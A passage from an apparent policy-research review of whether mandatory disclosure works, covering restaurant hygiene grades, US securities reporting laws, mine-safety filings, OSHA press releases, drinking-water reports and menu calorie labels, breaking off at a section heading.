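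None of this proves that the grades had no effect on health. Hospital admissions for food poisoning are so rare that a study could easily miss a real effect. Jin and Leslie counted between 309 and 431 such admissions a year in a county of more than nine million people, so a 20 per cent fall means roughly 60 to 90 fewer patients. A single salmonella outbreak linked to the poultry company Foster Farms in 2014 put more than twice that many Californians in hospital. In an earlier version of the critique, *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* (2017), Ho and colleagues said that methods strict enough to avoid false alarms could not detect even a substantial effect.

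### The reply, and what is left

In a reply in the same issue of the journal, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that hospital admissions for food-borne illness in Los Angeles had fallen relative to the rest of California. But they conceded that the fall was clear only against central and northern California, and was insignificant against the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rule had also improved hygiene in the neighbouring counties.

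Such spillovers are possible, since a chain with restaurants in both Los Angeles and Orange County might clean all its kitchens. But if they were large enough to hide the effect, they would also undermine the original study, which counted those neighbours in its comparison group. The timing is also hard to explain by spillovers. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, point out that the apparent effect arrives within the first three months of 1998 and is equally large across a region of 55,000 square miles. By Jin and Leslie's count, restaurants in Los Angeles itself had no card to display for about 85 per cent of that quarter. The outbreak is a much more likely explanation because it accounts for both the timing and the geography.

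According to Handan-Nader and Ho, Jin and Leslie accepted that results that included the missing term were "more trustworthy", and that publicity, political pressure and training might also have affected hygiene. The ordinance that created the cards also required restaurant managers to get a food-safety certificate, so even a fall confined to Los Angeles would not have shown the effect of the cards alone.

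Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on inspection scores and revenue, and those still stand. The revenue result is good evidence for the first part of the action cycle, in which diners saw the letter and some spent their money elsewhere. It is less certain that managers then cleaned their kitchens, because the evidence is a 5 per cent rise in inspection scores, and inspectors had begun to round scores up.

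The King County trial provides the best direct evidence on health. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which areas adopt a policy in random order and those still waiting serve as the comparison group. The trial measured reported illnesses instead of hospital admissions and had an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent effect. It found no evidence of a health benefit. It could have missed a smaller benefit, but probably not one as large as the famous Los Angeles estimate.

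### When the grades stop meaning much

American cities had tried restaurant grades long before Los Angeles. The US Public Health Service proposed them in 1940, and by one estimate about 400 cities used them in 1951. In 1976 the Food and Drug Administration dropped them from its model food code, amid doubts about their usefulness. *Fudging the Nudge* (Ho, 2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found two ways a grade can lose its value.

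San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947 and gives nearly all of them an A. Ho attributes this to grade inflation. Diners can therefore rarely use the grades to choose between restaurants, and owners have little reason to fear losing customers over them.

New York City's grades, introduced in July 2010, vary more but are less consistent. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (Meltzer, Rothbart and colleagues, 2015) summarises Ho's finding that a restaurant's earlier scores predicted less than 2 per cent of later grades. Ho thinks a likely reason is that the city's inspection rules are too complicated for inspectors to apply uniformly. He also found no visible reduction in food-borne illness. Grading drew inspectors away from the most hazardous restaurants, because they had to make return visits to settle the grades of lower-risk ones.

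Evaluations of New York's grading by Meltzer and Rothbart's research group are more favourable. The city adds up penalty points, so a lower score is better. A score of 13 or less earns an A, 14 to 27 a B, and 28 or more a C. Meltzer and colleagues found that final scores improved by about 4 points after grading began, or 17 per cent of the earlier average, and went on improving by about 0.25 points each quarter. Fines rose by about $65 per inspection at first, but the increase had disappeared by the second quarter.

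Those final scores somewhat overstate restaurants' hygiene. A restaurant that misses an A at its first inspection is inspected again within about a month, and only the second visit counts towards its final score. First-inspection scores, which better reflect ordinary conditions, initially got slightly worse. They may have improved later, since other researchers found more restaurants scoring in the A range on unannounced first visits. Owners can also contest a B or C at a tribunal and display a "Grade Pending" sign while they wait. Tribunals lowered penalty scores much more often once grades were public, which improved posted grades without any change in the kitchen.

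New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg, credited the grades with helping to raise total restaurant sales by 9.3 per cent, or $800 million. Meltzer and colleagues found no significant gain when they compared restaurants graded early with those graded later, and noted that other retail and hotel revenue was growing too.

For individual restaurants, however, the letter mattered. *What a Difference a Grade Makes* (Rothbart, Schwartz and colleagues, 2019) followed more than 15,000 New York restaurants over 28 months and controlled for their underlying compliance with hygiene rules. Compared with a B, an A raised revenue and reduced fines and the chance of closing, while a C lowered revenue and made closure more likely. The two revenue findings are compatible if diners moved from one restaurant to another without eating out more. But if Ho is right about the scores, some of that money moved because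 of differences that did little to predict which kitchen would be cleaner the next year.

Restaurant owners in New York had reasons to want an A besides attracting diners. The city inspected A restaurants once a year and C restaurants every four months, and from January 2011 it stopped fining restaurants that earned an A at inspection. The improvement in New York's scores therefore reflects the incentive of lighter enforcement as well as the grade posted in the window.

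## Separating gains to readers from changes in the company: mandatory financial reports

Hygiene grades in Los Angeles could help diners even if no kitchen got cleaner, because diners could move to restaurants that were already clean. Similarly, a law that makes companies publish their finances might leave investors better informed, so that they pay a fairer price for shares. It might also make managers run the company better because investors are watching, or reduce the harm the company does to workers, customers and neighbours. Each of these effects needs separate evidence, and most research on financial reporting concerns what investors know. Fung and colleagues rate financial reporting highly effective, but economists have argued since the 1960s about what it achieves.

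### What the law required

Before 1933 the federal government left financial reporting largely to the states and the stock exchanges. Many companies published accounts voluntarily, but a company that disliked one state's rules could reincorporate in another.

The Securities Act of 1933 covers the sale of new securities. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 covers shares that are already trading, and it created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to enforce the rules. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2005), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, sort the continuing duties into four. A company had to:

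- register with the SEC, giving three years of accounts and the names and pay of its directors and officers
- file annual and half-yearly reports, and report important events as they happened
- send shareholders a proxy statement before a vote, setting out the candidates for the board, managers' pay and any deals between the company and its officers
- report the shareholdings and trades of directors, officers and large shareholders.

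Companies listed on an exchange had all four obligations. Other companies' shares traded "over the counter", through dealers. Companies in this second group had to register and file reports if they had made a large public offering since 1936. The rest had none of these obligations, however big they were. Louis Loss, a Harvard law professor, criticized this double standard as glaringly illogical.

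In 1962 the SEC examined a random sample of over-the-counter companies and found that more than a quarter had issued no financial reports that year. When companies asked shareholders for their votes on new directors, 73 per cent left out the candidates' names and 95 per cent left out managers' pay. In August 1964 Congress extended all four duties to over-the-counter companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders. The shareholder threshold fell to 500 in 1966.

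### The argument over the 1930s laws

For about thirty years most securities lawyers took the value of mandatory disclosure laws for granted. They thought it unfair to pay more for a share than it was worth, and disclosure made that less likely. *Law, Share Price Accuracy and Economic Performance* (Fox, Durnev and colleagues, 2003) describes how financial economics undermined this view. If the market price of a widely traded share is right on average, a buyer who knows little about the company is as likely to pay too little as too much. For someone who holds shares in many companies over many years, the errors roughly cancel out. Disclosure then needs another justification, such as steering money towards better businesses or stopping managers from wasting it.

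The economist George Stigler (1964) compared new share issues before and after the Securities Act of 1933 and found that buyers did no better relative to the market afterwards. George Benston (1973) compared companies on the New York Stock Exchange that had kept their sales figures secret before 1934 with companies that had published them. He found little sign that forced disclosure had changed the returns or risk of the shares.

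Returns on new issues did become less variable. *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (Leuz and Wysocki, 2015) describes how supporters and opponents of the law interpreted this. Supporters thought investors could now judge risky shares better. Opponents replied that the riskiest companies had stopped selling to the public, and pointed to a shift from public bond offerings to private sales that was strongest among risky bonds. On this reading, the law had not made any company safer.

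The two sides also disagreed about fraud. Benston searched the literature of the period and found no more references to it before 1934 than after. Joel Seligman (1983) criticised the search, did his own and found much more fraud before the Act. Both relied on what writers of the time called fraud, which may not have included insider trading because it was then legal.

Evidence from the 1930s could hardly settle the question, because the 1934 Act covered every listed company at once, in the middle of the Depression, and left no clean comparison group. Benston's comparison companies had already chosen to publish their sales, but the Act applied to them too. Robert Daines and Charles Jones (2012) found that, after the Act, shares on the exchanges became easier to trade relative to shares sold over the counter. But the improvement was often greater for companies that had already published the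 required information than for those that had to start. The law may have made voluntary reports more credible, or something else may have made trading easier.

### Whether investors learned more

Binz and Graham (2022), in *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings*, examine the narrower question of whether profit announcements gave investors more information after 1934. They measure the earnings response coefficient, which is how far a share price moves for a given amount of profit news. If a company announces a rise in profit worth 1 per cent of its market value and its shares rise by 2 per cent, the coefficient is 2. The coefficient will be lower if investors doubt the figures.

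Like Benston, Binz and Graham compared companies that had published accounts without sales figures with companies that had included them. But they looked only at the three days around each announcement, which left little time for other news to affect the results. The two groups had responded similarly before the Act. They report that afterwards the coefficient more than doubled for the companies that had left out sales figures and stayed about the same for the others.

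The sales figures cannot explain this, since companies began publishing them gradually after 1934, whereas the response to profit news jumped at once and stayed at about the new level. Binz and Graham suggest that enforcement mattered more, because companies that left out sales probably had other weaknesses in their accounts, which a federal agency now policed. The response grew more in industries and states where the SEC was more active. That fits their explanation, although the SEC may have focused on those where the accounts were worst and had the most room to improve.

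This is good evidence that investors came to trust the accounts more. It does not show that managers ran their companies differently, and Binz and Graham draw no conclusion about whether the Act's benefits exceeded its costs.

Fox and colleagues found a similar gain from a later rule. From December 1980, the SEC required managers to disclose anything suggesting that recent results were a poor guide to future ones. The researchers measured how informative a share price is by how much it moves independently of the market, since news about one company should mostly move that company's shares. Prices became more informative after the rule by this measure, though it is imperfect because rumours can also move a single share. Fox and colleagues also cite comparisons between countries and industries in which more informative prices are associated with better use of capital, which would benefit people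 other than investors. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that the benefits of mandatory disclosure exceed its costs.

### The 1964 extension

The 1964 law is a better test because it changed the duties of some companies and not others. Greenstone and colleagues collected share prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies from printed issues of the newspaper *Barron's*. They compared these companies with ones listed on the New York and American exchanges, which already had all four duties, matching them by size and by the ratio of accounting value to market value. The table gives the over-the-counter companies' estimated gain in share value relative to the listed companies from January 1963 to November 1965. During that period, Congress debated and passed the law and most companies began to comply.

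| Duties before and after the law | Companies | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| None, then all four | 240 | 11.5 to 22.1% |
| Two, then all four | 738 | 1.9 to 8.4%, not statistically significant |
| None, and too small for the law | 124 | None detected |
| Two, and too small for the new ones | 94 | None detected |

The top figure is a weekly gap of 0.149 per cent added up over 148 weekly observations. The range reflects different ways of weighting the shares and choosing the comparison group. The gains for the 240 companies totalled $3.2 billion to $6.2 billion in 2005 dollars.

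These estimates depend on a standard statistical model that adjusts for the market's movement and for the different returns that small, cheap or recently rising shares tend to earn. Without these adjustments, the 240 companies beat their matched group by only 7.8 per cent, which could be chance. Greenstone and colleagues therefore ran other checks. In the 58 weeks after November 1965, when almost no news about the law was left to emerge, none of the groups showed abnormal returns. The method thus passed a placebo test similar to the one that overturned the Los Angeles hygiene result.

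They also ran an event study of each company's first filing. Shares of newly covered companies rose about 3.5 per cent more than the model predicted over the ten weeks in which the news reached the market, and were flat before and after. Companies filed at different times because their financial years ended at different times, so the study avoids the flaw Bui found in studies of the Toxics Release Inventory, where every company's news came out on the same day.

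Other researchers are less sure. Allen Ferrell's early finding of no gain may reflect a sample in which most companies already reported to the SEC, and the version published in 2007 found positive returns. Leuz and Wysocki describe a more serious challenge by Battalio, Hatch and Loughran (2011). If the disclosure required by the 1964 law was valuable, over-the-counter companies should have gained less from announcing a move to the New York exchange once they already had to disclose. Battalio, Hatch and Loughran found no significant difference. They also found that the dealers' association already required most of these companies to send shareholders certified accounts. Leuz and Wysocki reply that the SEC's requirements may have been stricter or better enforced.

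### New value or a transfer from insiders

Greenstone and colleagues think share prices rose because the law made it harder for managers and controlling shareholders to serve themselves at other shareholders' expense. This behavior, which they call diversion, includes inflated pay, pointless acquisitions and insider trading.

Suppose a company could pay its outside shareholders $100 a year, but its managers divert $20, so investors price the shares on the remaining $80. A disclosure law then shames or frightens the managers into taking only $10, so shareholders get $90 and the shares rise by 12.5 per cent. If the managers had been taking cash, they lose the $10 that shareholders gain, and no new value is created. If they had been spending that $10 on a grander office worth only $4 to them, they lose $4 while shareholders gain $10, which creates $6 of new value. The share price rises by the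 same amount in both cases. Greenstone and colleagues could see share prices but not what insiders lost, so they treat the total gain to shareholders as an upper limit on the gain to society.

The most direct evidence in the dispute that disclosure changed how companies performed comes from the 240 newly covered companies. Between 1962 and 1966 their profits grew by 35 to 44 per cent more, relative to their initial market value, than those of listed companies. Their average sales also grew much faster, though a minority of very fast growers account for much of that gap. These figures come from the companies' own accounts, and the rules for those accounts were changing at the time, so some of the extra profit may reflect a change in reporting. That is less likely to explain the growth in sales. The companies were also unusual, since many had stayed off the exchanges or avoided selling new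 shares to keep information private, and other companies might have gained less.

A shorter version of the study, by Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jørgensen (2006), appeared with a comment from Edmund Kitch, a law professor at the University of Virginia. Kitch suspected that disclosure simply made it easier to find out what a share was worth, so buyers would pay more for it. Consistent with this, the companies that gained most were those that had to publish accounts for the first time. Companies that added only proxy statements and reports on insiders' trades, the duties aimed most directly at diversion, showed no clear gain over the whole period. But they gained about 3.5 per cent in the weeks around their first filing, which Kitch's argument does not explain. Greenstone and colleagues replied that easier access to information was unlikely to be the full explanation, because profits and sales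 had risen too.

Whichever account is right, the gains go to shareholders. A company run more strictly in their interest might pollute less if pollution brings lawsuits, or more if filters are expensive. None of these studies measured injuries or emissions, so they give no reason to expect less harm to workers or the public. Researchers could test for that more directly once Congress required companies to include mine-safety records in their financial reports.

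### Companies that left instead of disclosing

Companies can also respond to a disclosure mandate by leaving the market it covers. The OTC Bulletin Board was a quotation service for shares in small companies, many of which were too small to be covered by the 1964 law. A 1999 rule required companies to file reports with the SEC to stay on it. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the rule forced smaller companies off the board. More than 2,600 companies, 76 per cent of that part of the market, ended up on the Pink Sheets, a less regulated service where shares are harder to sell.

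The decision to leave was associated with a fall of 6 to 25 per cent in a company's market value. But these companies were worth about $9 million on average, compared with $280 million for those that the 1964 law required to start disclosing from scratch, and audits and lawyers cost a small company more relative to its size. Share prices also fell around the rule change for the companies that stayed and began to file, although their shares became easier to trade.

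Companies that had been filing all along benefited most clearly. Their share prices rose and their shares became easier to trade, perhaps because the board they traded on now had a better reputation. That result depends on how well small NASDAQ companies serve as a comparison group.

Shareholders of the departing companies got no new information and were left with a worse market for their shares. *The Twilight Zone* (2017), a study of over-the-counter trading, reports that shares become harder to trade and more prone to crashes as disclosure requirements weaken, from the Bulletin Board to the Pink Sheets to the barely regulated Grey Market. Weaker companies may move to the venues with looser requirements, which would make the rules' effect look larger than it is.

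A mandate can look more effective than it is when companies leave to avoid it. After 1999 every company still on the Bulletin Board filed reports, so a study of only those companies would have found complete success. An evaluation should follow every company that was there before the rule. Greenstone and colleagues did this by sorting companies by their size before the 1964 law, so that a company that shrank to escape the law still counted.

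Some companies avoid a duty by staying small. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required auditors to vouch for companies' internal financial controls, but it eventually exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands. Peter Iliev (2010) compared companies just above and just below that line and estimated that compliance raised audit fees by 86 per cent, or about $530,000 for the average company in the sample. Other researchers found that companies took steps to stay under the line.

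### Loosening the rules in 2026

The fear that companies will leave public markets, or never join them, is now an argument for requiring less disclosure. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies replace their three quarterly reports with one half-yearly report containing the same kinds of information (Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer, 2026, *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*). The SEC's chair said the aim was to encourage companies "to go and stay public" (Atkins, 2026, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*).

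*SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (Almazora, 2026) reports that groups representing financial advisers and analysts warned that the SEC's plan for less frequent reports would widen gaps in information and raise costs. By 8 August the SEC had received more than 170,000 original comment letters, and 99.5 per cent opposed the change, according to a count in MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests*. The letters show how strongly readers value the reports, but they don't show that the reports improve companies. The plan was still a proposal in late November, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) carried criticism from accounting scholars who think the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms.

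The 1964 study cannot settle this argument because the companies in it came under a system of half-yearly reports. It is more relevant to another SEC proposal of November 2026, described in Law360's *SEC Finally Issues Proposal To Limit Exec Pay Disclosures*. The SEC wants to require pay disclosure for fewer senior officers and to count fewer perks as reportable. Greenstone and colleagues think disclosure restrains several kinds of diversion, including excessive pay and perks.

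In 2006 Greenstone and colleagues challenged advocates of looser rules to find a case of deregulation and test whether shareholders gained when their companies stopped disclosing. Letting companies report half-yearly could provide such a case. But companies would decide whether to switch, so researchers would face Benston's difficulty of comparing companies that had chosen their own groups.

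## Testing whether the place of publication matters: mine safety, workplace violations and drinking water

In 2010 Congress required companies that file reports with the SEC to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already free to read on a government website, which makes the law unusually useful to researchers testing whether the place of publication matters. If it made mines safer, the most likely explanation is that more people noticed the existing records, because the law disclosed nothing new.

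### Records that were already public

In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Condon's *Rules Would Require More Environmental Risk Disclosure in Mining* reports that inspectors had cited the mine for safety violations more than 600 times in the previous 18 months. A West Virginia senator responded by adding a provision to the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial regulation bill that Congress was drafting.

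The provision, section 1503, applies to companies that file with the SEC, most of which have publicly traded shares. Their quarterly and annual reports must list violations, penalties, deaths and pending legal cases for each American mine. A company must also file a Form 8-K, the form for urgent news, if inspectors issue an imminent danger order or warn of a pattern of violations. The form is due within four business days, even if the regulator has withdrawn the order by then, according to the law firm Ogletree Deakins.

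The regulator, the Mine Safety and Health Administration, inspects underground mines at least four times a year and surface mines at least twice. In its final rule, *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011), the SEC acknowledged that the regulator's website already listed inspections, violations and accidents for every mine in the country, so the new duty mostly repeated old information. David Lynn, a former chief counsel of the SEC division that deals with company filings, argued in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Specialized Corporate Disclosure* (2011) that the provision grew out of public policy concerns rather than any worry that shareholders lacked information.

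### Comparing two kinds of mine owner

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines owned by 151 companies that file with the SEC to mines whose owners do not. They counted citations per hour of inspection because inspectors who stay longer find more violations.

Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that, relative to the comparison group, citations at the covered mines fell by about 11 per cent and injuries by about 13 per cent. Labour productivity fell by 0.9 per cent. An earlier version by Christensen and colleagues put both safety improvements at about 11 per cent and described the evidence on productivity as only suggestive. A still earlier version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, put both improvements at about 10 per cent. The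 safety estimates changed little between versions, which is reassuring.

The three outcomes (injuries, citations and productivity) also help to check one another. Mine operators report their own injuries to the regulator, so a company worried about its filings might record fewer of them, but that would not reduce citations, which government inspectors write. Inspectors might have gone easier on companies that now had more to lose, as Los Angeles inspectors seem to have done with restaurants just short of an A, but that would not reduce injuries. Neither underreporting nor lenient inspections would lower productivity, but one would expect it to fall if the mines were putting more labour into safety.

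The comparison group matters because mines tend to get safer after a disaster anyway. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, found that in the second year after a disaster, mines in the same state had accident rates 18 to 80 per cent lower and productivity 11 per cent lower. A before-and-after study of section 1503 would have counted some of the response to Upper Big Branch as an effect of the law. Difference-in-differences removes that response only if it was about the same in both groups. If the press and politicians put more pressure on large listed companies than on small private ones, the estimate of 11 per cent for section 1503 is too high.

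Fewer injuries do not by themselves settle whether the law was worth having. By the working paper's estimate, the output lost after a disaster was worth about two and a half times as much as the safety improvement. That ratio may not apply to section 1503, which had a much smaller effect on productivity, but its costs and benefits still need to be compared. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, criticizes the law for leaving out every mine whose owner is not registered with the SEC.

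Hans Christensen, the study's lead author, later raised a related worry in *Issues to Consider before Mandating ESG Disclosures through Securities Regulation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022). He still thinks the disclosures made the covered mines safer. But he expects companies registered with the SEC to become less willing to run inherently dangerous mines, leaving them to private or foreign owners, and there is little evidence that those owners treat miners better. Similarly, small companies left the OTC Bulletin Board when they would have had to file reports. If private or foreign owners took over the most dangerous mines, the covered companies' average safety record would improve without any mine becoming safer.

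### Did investors notice?

Christensen and colleagues think the law worked by making investors more aware of safety. Investors may not have known about the regulator's website, or may have found its data hard to interpret, but they routinely read SEC filings, which the study calls "effectively the billboards of the financial community".

When a company reported an imminent danger order on a Form 8-K, the median share-price reaction was 1.4 percentage points worse than when the order appeared only on the regulator's website. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much after a Form 8-K report, and funds that advertise socially responsible investing reacted most strongly.

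This evidence is weaker than the evidence on citations and injuries. American companies have had to file a form for every such order since 2010, so most of the orders without a form probably date from before the law. Investors may have taken any danger order more seriously after Upper Big Branch, wherever they read about it. The size of the price reaction is also uncertain. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?* put the average fall in a company's value after a filing at only 0.39 per cent.

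Olsen and colleagues (2020), in *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures*, found that share prices did not respond to the safety incidents in coal companies' periodic reports. They found no sign of a response to most accidents that killed one miner, and only limited evidence of one when several died. Awuah-Offei and colleagues (2020), in *How Disclosure Requirements Move Markets*, compared one mining company's shares with a competitor's around the first company's safety disclosures and found no significant difference. They call the result preliminary because they studied only one company's disclosures.

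These findings can be reconciled with the 2017 study. An 8-K reports one serious event within days, while a quarterly report contains a table of counts, many of them weeks old, published alongside a lot of financial news. Investors might easily react to the 8-K and ignore the table.

Olsen and colleagues go further and conclude that such mandates are unlikely to achieve their policy goals unless research first establishes which incidents companies should have to report. Their share-price evidence doesn't support that conclusion, because Congress's aim was to make mines safer and the study did not measure injuries or citations. The lack of a share-price reaction does weaken the explanation that routine safety tables work through the stock market.

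The disclosures could also work in other ways. Chief executives have to certify their companies' annual and quarterly reports, so a table of citations that used to stay with the mine manager now passes through head office. That might be enough to get hazards fixed, though nobody has tested this separately. Campaign groups might also respond to the disclosures, but the only evidence is a master's thesis. *Does mandatory ESG disclosure play a role in NGOs' decisions* (Voh, 2023) matched 1,125 covered mines with 1,125 others and found that campaign groups did not target the covered ones more often after the law. However, the thesis dates the law from January 2012, when the SEC's final rule took effect, although companies had been filing since 2010, so its "before" period includes more than a year of disclosure.

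### Press releases about the worst violators

If awareness explains the mining result, other ways of drawing attention to existing records should also change behaviour. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which covers most American workplaces outside mining, provided an unintended test of this. It can inspect fewer than 1 per cent of workplaces a year, and it keeps the results in a public database that few people have reason to search.

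In May 2009 OSHA's headquarters told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000, or $45,000 in three of the ten regions. The releases described the violations and went to local newspapers and the trade press. Some regions already did this. In April 2009 OSHA announced penalties of $73,275 against a poultry plant in Gainesville, Georgia, and the local paper ran the story the same day. David Michaels, who ran the agency, called the policy "regulation by shaming". The agency does the publishing, so the policy is not a disclosure mandate, but it raises the same question of whether publishing existing information in a new place changes what companies do.

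Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, compared workplaces with penalties just above and just below the cutoff. A workplace with a $39,000 penalty probably has much the same problems as one with a $41,000 penalty, but the second is much more likely to end up in the newspaper. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, assumes that which side of the cutoff a case falls on is close to random. The assumption is plausible here because OSHA never announced the cutoff, so employers had no reason to negotiate their penalties down to $39,999, and penalties did not bunch on either side of it.

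Johnson was mainly interested in the neighbours, meaning other workplaces in the same sector within 5 kilometres, whose managers and workers were most likely to see the coverage. Over the next three years, inspectors found 0.40 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. But the regional offices did not follow the rule closely, and crossing the line raised the chance of a press release by only 24 percentage points. To get the effect of a press release itself, Johnson divides one by the other:

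0.40 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 1.7 fewer violations

Neighbours of workplaces just below the line averaged 2.3 violations, so this is a fall of about 73 per cent. Earlier research had found that an OSHA inspection cuts later violations at the same workplace by 28 to 48 per cent. Taken literally, these estimates imply that reading about a nearby employer's penalty reduced violations more than an inspection did.

The 73 per cent is a rough estimate. The standard errors in Johnson's online appendix imply a plausible range of about 0.4 to 2.9 fewer violations, and 2.9 is more than the average workplace had to begin with. The effect was smaller further away, at 0.66 fewer violations, or 30 per cent, within 50 kilometres.

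People often quote a different number from the study, that one press release deters as many violations as 210 inspections. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a figure of at least 40. The draft counted only the 20 or so later inspections within 5 kilometres of each publicised workplace. The number seems to have grown mainly because there are about 340 inspections within 50 kilometres, so even a modest improvement at each produces a large total. The estimate depends on how far the effect is assumed to spread and on how many violations an ordinary inspection deters.

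The evidence that press releases have an effect is stronger than the evidence on its size. Johnson ran placebo tests like those the Los Angeles hospital result failed, and found no effect at false cutoffs set at other penalty levels. Before 2009, a penalty above $40,000 made no difference to neighbouring workplaces in regions that did not yet use that rule, but it did in New England and the Southeast, which already used it. The results were also similar for inspections that OSHA had planned in advance. This matters because complaints and accidents trigger many of the other inspections, and a press release could affect how often complaints and accidents occur.

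Injuries seem to have fallen too. Deaths, and accidents that put three or more workers in hospital, automatically trigger an inspection, and employers find it much harder to hide a death than a minor injury. In the 2017 draft, groups of workplaces near one with a penalty just above the cutoff had 0.13 fewer of these inspections over three years, a drop of 47 per cent. Such accidents are rare, though, and the estimate is only just statistically significant.

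There is less evidence about the publicised workplaces themselves. They had fewer violations at later inspections, but the sample is small, and the result is no longer statistically significant once Johnson leaves out inspections prompted by complaints, referrals and accidents.

### Why neighbours responded

Newspapers were more likely to print OSHA's releases in places where the main paper was small. Among workplaces 5 to 50 kilometres away, the effect of a release was two to three times as large in those places as where the main paper had a wide circulation. This is fairly direct evidence that it matters whether people see a release, since OSHA was sending out the same kind of release about the same kind of violation in both.

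Union strength mattered even more. In counties with strong unions, a press release led to about 1.8 fewer violations at workplaces within 10 kilometres, but it had no detectable effect where unions were weak. Johnson found the same split between states without right-to-work laws and states with them. These laws stop unions and employers from making union fees a condition of a job. He infers that employers comply to avoid trouble with their workers, who can use bad publicity to demand changes if they have bargaining power. However, strongly unionised counties differ from others in many ways, and the cutoff doesn't make them comparable.

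Managers may also have been afraid of OSHA. If they learned from a release what inspectors were looking for, they should have fixed mainly the kinds of violation it described. Johnson found that the violations named in the release and all the others fell equally, by 0.22, and takes this as evidence against this explanation. But the named violations were less common to begin with, so the same fall was 25 per cent for them and 15 per cent for the others. Managers may have learned something about the agency's priorities, or they may just have started to expect an inspection.

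The policy may also have had more effect because it was unexpected. Until 2009 managers in most regions had little reason to think that a penalty would make the news, so they learned of a new risk from the first release nearby. The releases also covered only the worst cases, since about 99 per cent of inspections ended in penalties below the cutoff. A routine notice about every employer would probably attract less attention. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) adds that the decline of unions and local newspapers could weaken the effect.

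### Water reports in the post

American water suppliers have to tell customers about violations of drinking-water rules. In 1996 Congress also required an annual report to every customer, covering the year's violations and the levels of contaminants in the water. Federal rules required suppliers to mail the report to each household, but let states excuse those serving fewer than 10,000 people.

Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The impacts of the "right to know"*, studied records from 517 community water systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. They estimate that having to mail the reports led larger suppliers to cut their total violations by 30 to 44 per cent. The more serious health violations fell by 40 to 57 per cent, so the improvement was not limited to late paperwork.

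These are large effects for an annual report to customers. Supplier size could explain some of the difference, because big suppliers have more engineers and money than small ones and could respond faster to any new rule or treatment technology that arrived in the same years. Suppliers also take their own water samples, so some of the fall could reflect changes in how they tested. This is also a less pure test of prominence than the mining law, because for many households the annual report must have been the first summary they had ever seen, even though the state already had the violation records and customers could look up their supplier in an EPA database by 2004.

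A household on mains water has only one supplier, so customers could not switch. This removes the step in the action cycle where, in the restaurant case, diners eat somewhere else. Water customers can still complain, and many Massachusetts suppliers are town departments that answer to elected officials. A manager who knows that every voter in town will receive a list of the year's violations has a reason to prevent violations, even if most voters throw the list away.

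In all three cases the violations were already on record, but they became harder to miss for investors reading a filing, workers and managers reading the local paper, or householders opening their post. Prominence is one ingredient of embedded information and costs little to provide, but it was not enough on its own. Johnson's results suggest that where unions were weak, local news of violations at one plant led to no change at other workplaces nearby.

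## Finding out what companies changed: calorie counts on menus

Customers see calorie counts on a menu as they order, usually next to the price, so the counts are close to an ideal example of embedded information. Menus also list everything a chain sells, so researchers can check both whether companies responded to the mandate and exactly what they changed. In England, chains dropped some higher-calorie dishes and added slightly lower-calorie ones, but the dishes that stayed on the menu had as many calories as before.

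### The rules and the two ways they could work

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 requires chains with at least 20 US locations to post the calories in their prepared food. The government postponed enforcement several times, once with a day's notice (Grummon, Petimar and colleagues, 2021, *Changes in Calorie Content of Menu Items at Large Chain Restaurants*). Many chains had already put up their labels by the time enforcement began in May 2018.

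Since 6 April 2022, businesses in England with at least 250 employees have had to show the calories in each portion of unpackaged food and soft drink where customers choose what to buy. They must also state that adults need around 2,000 kcal (commonly called calories) a day. Abu Dhabi will require calorie counts on menus from June 2027 (Al Amir, *Abu Dhabi mandates calorie labelling on restaurant menus from June 2027*).

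Calorie labels could reduce the calories people eat in two ways. Customers might order something lighter after seeing the figures. Chains might also change what they sell, either because they expect customers to react or because they would be embarrassed to print a very high number. The second effect could help even customers who never read the labels.

Chains can change what they sell by reformulating existing items (altering the recipe or portion size) or by dropping items and adding new ones. Suppose a pub sells a 900 kcal burger, a 700 kcal pie and a 500 kcal salad, an average of 700 kcal.

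- If the pub puts less cheese in the burger and cuts it to 840 kcal, the average falls to 680. Everyone who orders the burger eats 60 kcal less without having to decide anything.
- If it adds a soup with 300 kcal, the average falls to 600, but people who keep ordering the burger eat as much as before.
- If it drops the burger, the average also falls to 600. The effect depends on whether burger eaters switch to the pie or go to another pub.

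Reformulation moves the average least in this example, but it is the only change certain to reach the people who order the burger.

### What the chains changed

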